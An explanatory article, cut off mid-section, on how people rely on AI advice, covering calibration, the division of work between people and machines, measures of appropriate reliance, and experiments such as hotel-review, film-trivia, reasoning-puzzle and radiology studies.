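# Reliance on AI and the division of work between people and AI systems

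## Reliance, delegation and checking: the basic terms

Reliance on AI means using an AI system's output, such as by taking the route it suggests, sending the letter it drafted or refusing the loan it scored as risky. People who work with these systems choose, case by case or task by task, whether to follow the output, check it first, hand over the whole job or do the work themselves. Human factors engineers and psychologists have studied such choices since the mid-twentieth century, at first with autopilots, air-traffic control and factory equipment. Computer scientists joined them once machines began to make predictions. The subject broadened again when chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf) took on whole tasks.

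People can follow a machine too readily or ignore it too readily, and both cause harm. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the pilots of an Airbus A320 who did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft. It also describes the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of their benefit.

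### Three ways to share the work

In some arrangements, the AI advises and a person decides. For example, a driver's phone suggests leaving the motorway early to avoid a jam, and she can take the exit or drive past it. Similarly, a judge may read a computed risk score before passing sentence.

A tenant asks a chatbot to write to his landlord about a broken boiler. He reads the draft, corrects the date the heating failed, and sends it. Asking the chatbot to write the letter is delegation, which means having an AI system or another person carry out a task or decide a case. Reading the draft is verification, the effort a worker spends checking AI output before using it.

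In some arrangements the AI decides alone, as when a spam filter moves a message to the junk folder and the recipient never learns that it came. Many organisations let the AI decide some cases and send the rest to people, which is called selective automation.

People's actions determine which arrangement is in force, even if the procedure manual prescribes a different one. If the tenant sends the letter without reading it, nobody has checked it. A clerk who approves every recommendation within two seconds has in effect let the AI decide alone.

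Researchers know far more about advice than about the other two arrangements. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of people's preferences about AI agents, reports that in most earlier work the human made the decisions and the AI assisted on tasks the researchers had picked. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between research on delegation, which covers what people will hand over, and research on reliance, which covers what happens after the output arrives.

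### Reliance and trust

Reliance is an act, while trust is an attitude that can lead to it. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

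People can also rely on a system they distrust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a system that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, because of a bad experience with it. She may still base her sentence on the score because she has no alternative or wants to pass on some of the responsibility. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which used think-aloud sessions and interviews, students relied heavily on AI systems even though they trusted human experts more. They relied less on the experts because social barriers made it harder to ask them. Interviews can't establish how common this pattern is, but because trust and reliance can differ, a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

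Whether an act of reliance was good depends on the advice. Liao sets out the possibilities in a four-cell table in the 2025 talk *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, slightly reworded here.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate |

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers calculate rates from these outcomes in several ways, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent studies, found three competing views of what reliance is.

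The table classifies outcomes, so a sensible decision can still fall in one of its bad cells. Suppose a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100 and its user cannot tell which five are wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time, but this still produces five cases of overreliance.

The table also assumes that advice is either right or wrong and that people take it whole. Liao points out that much chatbot output fits neither assumption. A user may adopt two paragraphs and edit a third, or keep only an idea. Whether the output is right also depends on who judges it. For example, a job seeker wants a persuasive cover letter, the employer wants a truthful one, and rival applicants have an interest in fairness. Lee and See had already acknowledged in 2004 that reliance is often a matter of degree, but they kept the two-way split because it made the discussion manageable. The split remains the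 clearest scheme available for decisions with a checkable answer.

### Calibrated probabilities, false positives and false negatives

To follow good advice and reject bad, a person needs some idea of how likely the advice is to be right. Liao presents the choice as a comparison of two expected values. Let *m* be the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, *h* her estimate of the chance that she would be right herself, *R* the reward for a correct decision and *L* the loss from a wrong one.

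Value of relying = *m* × *R* − (1 − *m*) × *L*

Value of not relying = *h* × *R* − (1 − *h*) × *L*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (*m* − *h*) × (*R* + *L*), so she should rely whenever *m* is larger than *h*. With *m* at 0.9, *h* at 0.8, a reward of 10 and a loss of 40, relying is worth 5 and not relying is worth 0. On this account, overreliance and underreliance come from errors in her estimates of the chances or the stakes. The stakes can also differ between the two lines. If an employer punishes mistakes made by going against the AI's advice more harshly than mistakes made by following it, a worker may follow advice she believes is worse than her own judgement.

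Many systems supply a figure for *m* by attaching a probability to each answer. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers turn out to be true. If a tool marks 200 invoices as "80% likely to be genuine" and about 160 of them are, it is calibrated at that level. If only 120 are genuine, the tool is overconfident, and its 80% should be read as 60%. Calibration is a property of many cases together, so a single invoice cannot show whether the tool is calibrated.

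A calibrated figure can still be useless for telling cases apart. If 80% of invoices are genuine, a tool that gives every invoice an 80% chance of being genuine is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the forgeries. Conversely, a poorly calibrated figure can still help tell cases apart. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's stated probability of resolving a conjecture averaged 0.617, while the observed rate was 0.103. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), was 0.351. Lower scores are better, and stating 0.103 for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09.

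Yet the model's ranking of the conjectures was informative. When one conjecture that the model resolved was paired with one that it did not, the model had assigned the higher probability to the resolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A mathematician could reasonably have used the probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first, but one who planned on six successes in ten would have got only one. The success rate is not a fixed property of the model either, because it came from an exploratory campaign without a fixed budget of effort.

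Better models do not reliably bring better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions in July 2026, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Brier scores ran from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An organisation that swaps in a more accurate model therefore has to check its stated probabilities afresh. (Older writing on automation uses "calibration" in another sense. For Lee and See it is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do.)

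A system that looks for something, such as spam, fraud or a tumour, can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a false alarm, as when a spam filter sends a job offer to the junk folder. A false negative is a miss, as when a fraudulent message reaches the inbox. Designers usually set a threshold above which the system raises the alarm, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Overreliance and underreliance describe how a person responds to the system's output. Someone who accepts either kind of error overrelies, and someone who dismisses a true alarm underrelies.

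### From Fitts's list to levels of autonomy

The attempt to divide work between people and machines on scientific grounds is usually traced to a report on American air-traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. In it, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) listed eleven things that either people or the machines of the day could do better.

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
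|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
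| Exercising judgement | |

The list's makers were more cautious than a literal reading of it, which would automate everything in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people. They warned that they could not "foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They also doubted that people could watch over automatic equipment and take charge when it failed, because people grow bored and inattentive during long inactivity. They proposed instead that machines should monitor people, for instance through equipment that prevents a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Their doubt is directly relevant to every arrangement in which the AI does the task and a person checks it.

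By the 1990s automation was in place and researchers could study how people used it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as neglecting it. "Use" is their neutral term for operators choosing to switch automation on or off. They call it abuse when designers and managers automate functions without regard to the effect on human performance and leave operators with the remaining tasks. Eckhardt and colleagues apply misuse and disuse to single pieces of AI advice, calling them overreliance and underreliance. Abuse does not fit in the four-cell table because it happens before a worker sees any advice.

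Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers overlook how rare the target event is. Suppose 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a detection system catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. Staff receive about 109 alarms, of which 9 are real. A worker who finds nothing wrong eleven times out of twelve soon stops looking closely. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 20 but catch only 6 of the frauds. Staff would then have more reason to heed each alarm, but the system would miss three more frauds.

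A second line of work treated automation as a matter of degree rather than a choice between person and machine. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later extended the idea to four stages of a job, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, the driver's phone gathers the traffic data and works out the route without her, but she decides whether to follow it and steers the car.

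*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when the agent fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs consent. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The paper leaves open how to keep approvers from drifting into "meaningless approvals", the same worry that was raised about human monitors in 1951. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to sort the agents that organisations build for themselves, and prescribes stricter controls as autonomy rises.

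### Why a fixed list no longer settles the division

Fitts later called his list "trivial and somewhat misleading", but engineers went on using it. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend it as a simple theory that captures the main pattern in automation: people automate a function when the machine does it better, and otherwise have little reason to. They accept that it leaves out motivation, training, cost and much else. They argue that rival theories that focus on cooperation between person and machine do not provide a basis for deciding whether to automate a given function.

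Comparing the performance of people and machines is still a sound principle, but the lists of what each does better go out of date. In 1951 Fitts and colleagues could write that nobody had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning. In November 2026 Khaitan and colleagues reported a model that resolved about one in ten of the open research conjectures it attempted. Developers now release new models every few months, so a comparison may be wrong within months. It may also be wrong for one kind of case and still right for another that looks much the same to the people doing the work.

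The human column of the list also changes. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), object that such lists treat a machine as a substitute for a person in a job that otherwise stays the same. They argue that automation transforms the work and that people adapt their skills and routines to it. Fitts and colleagues had already noted, for example, that a pilot who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may lose some of his skill at landing by hand. With generative AI, people often shift from producing work to evaluating it, and the research summarised in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* suggests that the time spent evaluating can reduce the time saved. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites a finding that knowledge workers with more confidence in AI report putting less critical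 thought into their work.

Somebody in a claims office must still decide which claims a person will read, so Dekker and Woods go too far in concluding that designers should stop asking who does what and ask instead how to make people and machines get along. But their objection does mean that the office should compare whole arrangements of people and model, using the current model and people who are already used to it. A test of the model alone against the clerk alone, run before the model arrived, misses how the clerk's work will have changed after six months beside it.

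## Measuring whether people rely on AI when they should

To compare different arrangements of people and AI, an organisation has to know how its staff use AI advice. Counting how often they follow it can overstate their reliance, because a clerk who agrees with a tool may have reached the same answer without it. Most researchers therefore record each person's judgment before showing them the advice.

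### The two-answer experiment

Psychologists first used this method to study how people take advice from one another. When the adviser is an AI system, each case has three steps.

1. The person studies the case and answers it unaided, often adding how confident she is.
2. The AI's recommendation appears, sometimes with an explanation.
3. She answers again, and may keep or change her first answer.

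The researchers already know the right answer, so they can score the first answer, the advice and the final answer.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, earning 12 cents for every correct answer on top of a base payment. The AI was a simple text classifier with 86% accuracy, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. At its usual accuracy, it would have given each person only two or three wrong answers. About half the participants saw only the AI's answer, and the rest also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most.

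In the one-step version of the experiment, the person sees the case and the AI's advice together and answers once. The researchers learn whether her answer matches the advice and whether it is right, but not whether the advice changed her answer. If she and the AI both call a fake review genuine, the AI may have done harm by leading her away from a correct judgement, or it may only have failed to correct a mistake she would have made anyway.

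The two-step version has its own drawback. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions include no unaided first answer, and that people may stick to an answer once they have given it. In one image-classification experiment they reanalysed, people followed the AI less and made less accurate final decisions when they had to answer first than when they saw its advice from the start. Two-step experiments may therefore understate how much people rely on advice that is already on the screen when they open a case.

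### Five measures

Four of the common measures are shares of cases.

| Measure | What researchers count | Out of which cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice | All cases |
| Switch rate | Changes from the person's answer to the AI's | Those where her first answer differed from the advice |
| Relative AI reliance | Changes to the AI's answer | Those where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right |
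| Relative self-reliance | First answers that she kept | Those where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong |

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the last two. Both exclude all cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, because we then can't tell from her final answer whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

The fifth measure, weight of advice, is for numerical estimates. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, give it as the distance the person moved divided by the distance she could have moved:

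Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If an estate agent values a house at £200,000, the AI suggests £300,000 and she settles on £250,000, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it in full. (The appendix of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* prints the fraction upside down, which would give 2 here.) Like the agreement and switch rates, the weight measures only how far she followed the advice. If the house sells for £210,000, the advice made her estimate worse, but the weight is still 0.5.

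### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose an AI advises a clerk on whether to pay each of 100 insurance claims. Her initial decisions, made before she sees the AI's advice, compare with that advice as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clerk right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Clerk wrong** | 20 | 10 |

The clerk would score 70 alone, and the AI would score 80. Let *a* be her relative AI reliance and *h* her relative self-reliance, and assume that she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. She then gets the 60 cases that both had right correct and the 10 that both had wrong incorrect. She also gets a share *a* of the 20 cases that only the AI had right, and a share *h* of the 10 that only she had right.

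Final score = 60 + 20*a* + 10*h*

To beat the AI's 80, she needs 20*a* + 10*h* to exceed 20, so *h* must be greater than 2 − 2*a*. If she accepts nine in ten good corrections (*a* = 0.9), she has to resist only a little over a fifth of the bad ones. If *a* is 0.7, *h* must be above 0.6. If *a* is 0.5 or below, she cannot beat the AI even if she resists all the bad advice. Accepting good corrections matters more here only because she has 20 cases to gain and 10 to lose, and resisting bad advice would matter more if those numbers were reversed.

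The formula also shows why a high agreement rate does not prove that the clerk relies on the AI when she should. She and the AI already agree on 70 claims before she sees its advice, so her agreement rate would be 70% even if she never looked at it. The table compares five ways she might treat the 30 disagreements.

| How she treats disagreements | *a* | *h* | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Final score |
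|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 1 | 70% | 0% | 70 |
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 80 |
| Accepts most good advice and no bad advice | 0.75 | 1 | 85% | 50% | 85 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 85% | 50% | 75 |
| Accepts little good advice and all bad advice | 0.25 | 0 | 85% | 50% | 65 |

In the last three rows, her rate of agreeing with the AI stays the same, and so does her rate of switching. But her score ranges from 85, which is higher than she or the AI would score alone, to 65, which is lower than she would score alone.

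Campagner and colleagues found a similar gap between agreement and benefit among professionals. They examined more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians who read MRI scans, X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy images with AI advice. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely between the four settings. With the MRI scans, clinicians often kept a wrong first answer when the advice was right, so the AI helped less than it could have.

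Even overreliance rates can differ widely for the same behaviour. Suppose the clerk has an *h* of 0.3, so that she follows bad advice on 7 of the 10 claims that only she had right. That is 70% of the cases in which the AI could have misled her. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* divides by all 30 disagreements instead, which gives 23%. A researcher who ran the one-step version would also count the 10 claims that both got wrong, and would report that she accepted 17 of 20 wrong recommendations, or 85%. Readers therefore need to know which cases the researchers divided by to interpret an overreliance rate.

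### Reading the two reliance measures together

A high value on only one of the two reliance measures doesn't show good judgement, because a clerk who never follows the AI has perfect relative self-reliance and one who always follows it has perfect relative AI reliance. If someone switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, *a* and *h* add up to 1, so only a sum above 1 shows that she can tell good advice from bad.

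The hotel-review results look different in this light.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Sum | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict only** | 29.6% | 71.9% | 1.01 | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| **Verdict with highlighted words** | 38.9% | 69.5% | 1.08 | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People who saw only the verdict switched in 29.6% of the cases where switching would have helped and in 28.1% of those where it would have done harm. They were reluctant to switch and showed almost no ability to tell when they should. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless take the 71.9% who rightly did not switch as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

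The highlights raised relative AI reliance by nine points, which was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell by about two points, which was not significant, and Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people had not simply become more willing to follow the AI. They are probably right, but the experiment was too small to confirm this, because its margin of error also includes a nine-point fall in relative self-reliance.

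The choice of reviews also matters. Half the advice was wrong, so the classifier alone would have scored only 50%. With its usual mix of right and wrong advice, it would have scored 86%. The people who saw highlights would have scored about 67% with that mix, if they had behaved the same way and had been equally good at judging the reviews the classifier got right and the ones it got wrong. Their reluctance to switch lowered their accuracy only a little in the experiment but would have lowered it a great deal in ordinary use, although there they might also have learned to trust the classifier more.

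### Separating how much people rely from which advice they follow

A person can be right to follow advice that turns out to be wrong, as with the user in the previous section who could not spot the tool's few errors. Counting such cases as overreliance can point to the wrong remedy. For example, a clerk with an *a* of 0.9 and an *h* of 0 scores 78, which is 12 short of the 90 she could reach with perfect choices. Ten of those 12 errors come from following bad advice, so she seems to rely on the AI too much. Yet if she always followed its advice, her score would rise to 80.

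Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision maker who sees the case, the human's own answer and the AI's answer. She knows how often the human and the AI are each right in similar cases, and she always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. She still makes mistakes when nothing in the case indicates which answer is right.

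Suppose that 18 of the clerk's 30 disagreements with the AI concern typed claims and 12 concern handwritten ones. The AI is right in 16 of the 18 typed cases but only 4 of the 12 handwritten cases. The ideal decision maker follows the AI on typed claims and keeps the clerk's answer on handwritten ones, so she scores 60 + 16 + 8 = 84. She gets the other 6 disagreements wrong because nothing she can see distinguishes them from the rest.

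Guo and colleagues then consider an ideal decision maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does but can choose in which cases. Her score divides the real person's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss is how much the ideal decision maker loses by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the remaining gap between her score and that of the real person, who follows the AI equally often but in the wrong cases.

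| | Clerk follows the AI in 18 disagreements picked at random | Clerk follows the AI in all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideal score** | 84 | 84 |
| **Ideal score at the clerk's rate of following** | 84 | 80 |
| **Clerk's expected score** | 76 | 80 |
| **Reliance loss** | 0 | 4 |
| **Discrimination loss** | 8 | 0 |

The clerk who picks at random follows the AI exactly as often as she should, so she needs to know that it struggles with handwriting, and telling her to trust it more or less would not help. The clerk who always follows the AI loses 4 points by relying on it too much. Her discrimination loss is zero because she never chooses between following and not following, so it does not show that she can tell good advice from bad. She can gain from following the AI less only if she also learns where it goes wrong. Guo and colleagues accept that, in practice, a step to reduce one loss will probably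 affect the other.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it more often than the ideal decision maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help users see where the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust in it.

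Lai and Tan (2019), whose participants also looked for fake hotel reviews, used an AI that was consistently better than the people. Even the ideal decision maker gained almost nothing by consulting the human answers, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together than the AI alone. Researchers can check for this problem before a trial, since they need only the unaided answers of the people and the AI.

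In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Predicting first brought their overall rate of reliance closer to the ideal but did not help them choose when to rely on the AI.

The framework covers only a choice between two answers, so it does not fit a numerical estimate that ends up in between, or a draft that the user rewrites. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every case is different. If researchers treat each review as unique, the ideal decision maker in effect knows the outcome in advance, which makes real people look worse than they are. Guo and colleagues used this high estimate for their main results, then grouped similar cases to get a more cautious one, and report that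 their conclusions held. Discrimination loss also does not show whether a person has misjudged the AI or herself.

### When more reliance looks like better reliance

Schoeffer and colleagues make a related point about interventions, such as explanations or a new screen layout. Suppose that an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and that its users cannot tell when. If they follow it on a share *A* of the questions, picked at random, their expected accuracy is:

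Accuracy = 0.7 × *A* + 0.3 × (1 − *A*)

Suppose an AI answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and people are as likely to follow it when it is wrong as when it is right. If they follow it 70% of the time, their accuracy is 58%. If a more confident-looking display persuades them to follow it 90% of the time, their accuracy rises to 66%, although they are no better at spotting its errors. An experiment that reported only accuracy would make the new display seem to improve people's judgement.

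How often people follow an AI's recommendations shows little on its own about whether they rely on it when they should. If an AI is right on seven of ten decisions, each with two options, and a person follows seven of its recommendations, she can get 4, 6, 8 or 10 decisions right, depending on which seven she follows.

Schoeffer and colleagues report both the share of recommendations that people follow and a score for the quality of their reliance. The score runs from 0, the worst accuracy possible when people follow that share of recommendations, to 1, the best. In one experiment they reanalysed, people followed 61.0% of recommendations when explanations highlighted features relevant to the task and 56.5% when explanations highlighted gendered features. The quality scores hardly differed, at 0.50 and 0.52 respectively, and the score was 0.53 without any explanation. The explanations changed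 how often people overrode the AI but did not make them better at choosing when to do so.

The quality score that random guessing produces depends on how often a person follows the AI. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a person who follows half its advice at random scores 0.5, and one who follows 70% at random scores 0.3. Schoeffer and colleagues present the score as comparable across studies, but it is safer to compare each result with what guessing would produce at the same rate of following.

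They also call it optimal to follow an AI as often as it is right, for instance 70% of the time if it is 70% accurate. That holds for someone who can pick out every error. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad would be right 58% of the time by following this rule and 70% of the time by always following the AI. So if a tool is wrong three times in ten, a manager should not set staff a target of overriding three in ten of its recommendations.

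### How closely the experiments resemble real work

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, published in April 2026, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice. The experiments used different measures, and the most common, used in 16, was the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Twenty asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Practice in the wider field is probably less careful, because the review excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching.

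The review's doubts about realism are more serious. Twenty of the experiments studied novices, mostly paid online workers, and in almost half the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI, which lets researchers control exactly when the advice is wrong, but people may respond differently to a real system. Most experiments covered a single session, so they could not show how reliance changes as people get to know a tool.

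Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, reviewed the tasks used in studies and similarly argued that research largely overlooks realistic decisions. The two reviews share two authors, so their conclusions are not independent, but the hotel-review experiment illustrates their point. Its participants were right about 55% of the time before they saw any advice, barely better than chance. An experienced claims handler knows far more about her cases, has used the same tool for months and has to answer for her mistakes. Any of these differences could change how well she tells good advice from bad.

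The technology has also changed since these experiments. Most of the models that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists are classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers. The paper found little work on measuring reliance on generative AI, whose output often has no single correct version. The formulas still apply wherever an answer can be marked right or wrong, but the percentages from these experiments poorly predict what staff will do with a chatbot or agent released in 2026.

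An organisation can run the two-answer experiment with its own staff, its current model and past cases whose outcomes it knows. The main difficulty is getting enough cases. In the 100-claim example, only 10 claims bear on relative self-reliance. If the clerk keeps her own answer on 6 of them, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8, a range that includes both success and failure for someone with an *a* of 0.7. Adding extra cases in which the AI was wrong would narrow the range sooner, but staff who see so many errors may become warier than they are at work. Keeping the usual mix avoids this problem, but it takes nearly 1,000 claims to produce about 100 relevant ones.

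## When people follow AI advice and when they override it

Published experiments have found both that people rely on AI too much and that they rely on it too little. In some, people adopt an AI system's wrong answers even though they could say they don't know. In others, trained professionals give too little weight to an AI that is more accurate than most of them. An employer who had read only one group of experiments would teach staff either to be warier of AI or to defer to it more, depending on the group.

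The disagreement over whether people follow or override algorithmic advice predates chatbots. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported in *Algorithm aversion* that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. Both findings can be true. For example, a driver may prefer her satnav to a passer-by's directions and still switch it off after it sends her down a dead end.

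### Wrong answers to film questions

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the chatbot they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or write "I don't know", whether or not they had access to the chatbot.

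The five experiments involved 3,132 people. In Studies 1a to 3, participants chose whether to ask for the AI's answer, and in Study 4 it appeared automatically. The chatbot answered live in Study 1a but failed on about a tenth of requests, so the later studies used saved answers. In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

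| Study | People | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1a** | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| **1b** | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| **2** | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **3** | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
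| **4** | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Among unpaid participants without the AI, average confidence was 30 and 28% of answers were correct, so on average they judged their own knowledge well. With the AI, average confidence was 76 and only 10% of answers were correct.

This confidence largely explains the missing "I don't know" answers. A right answer earned as much as a wrong one cost, so participants could expect to gain money by answering whenever their chance of being right was above 50%. Paid participants with the AI rated their confidence at 74 on average, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. But that estimate was far too high, and in Study 3 they lost about 6 cents per question, while paid participants without the AI lost about half a cent.

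Money made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, they asked for the AI's answer to 4.5 of the six questions on average, down from 5.3, and got more questions right. They also said "I don't know" a little more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would increase "I don't know" answers less when the AI was available, but none of the three paid studies showed this.

The researchers argue that people cannot have been sensibly handing the question to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong, but nothing in the procedure told participants that. In July 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered most of the six questions correctly, so someone used to such models had some reason to expect a right answer. It is harder to justify the fall in correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, because people gave up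 answers they would otherwise have got right. No one has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, mixed right and wrong advice, which let them see whether people could tell the two apart. Their 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

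Participants could consult GPT-4o inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when set to be wrong. Average confidence was 77% with the AI and 65% without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

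People opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. The next table shows how often they then adopted the chat's answer in each of the three experiments. The gap in the last column would be zero if people could not tell good advice from bad.

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| **Experiment 2, no time limit** | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
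| **Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle** | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| **Experiment 3, no payment or feedback** | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| **Experiment 3, payment and feedback** | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. People who consulted a wrong AI followed its advice four times in five, but this overstates how often it changed their minds, because the wrong advice was the answer people tend to give unaided. Participants did not record an answer before they opened the chat, so the study could not count changes of mind directly. The fall in accuracy, from 45.8% without an AI to 31.5% with a wrong one, is a better guide. If people who left the chat closed did as well as those without an AI, about 27 right answers were lost for every 100 times someone consulted a wrong AI. That is a serious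 loss, but it is about a third of the 80 cases in which people followed the wrong advice.

The label also goes beyond what they measured. They counted every adopted wrong answer as surrender, whether the participant had read the explanation carefully and found it convincing or had copied the answer without reading the explanation.

### Radiologists who gave a good AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how radiologists used an AI, without altering its errors. The paper first appeared in July 2023, and the AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. The way the radiologists used it is still informative.

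The 227 radiologists estimated the probability that patients had certain chest abnormalities. They always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some read the same cases with and without the AI. The standard for a correct diagnosis was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

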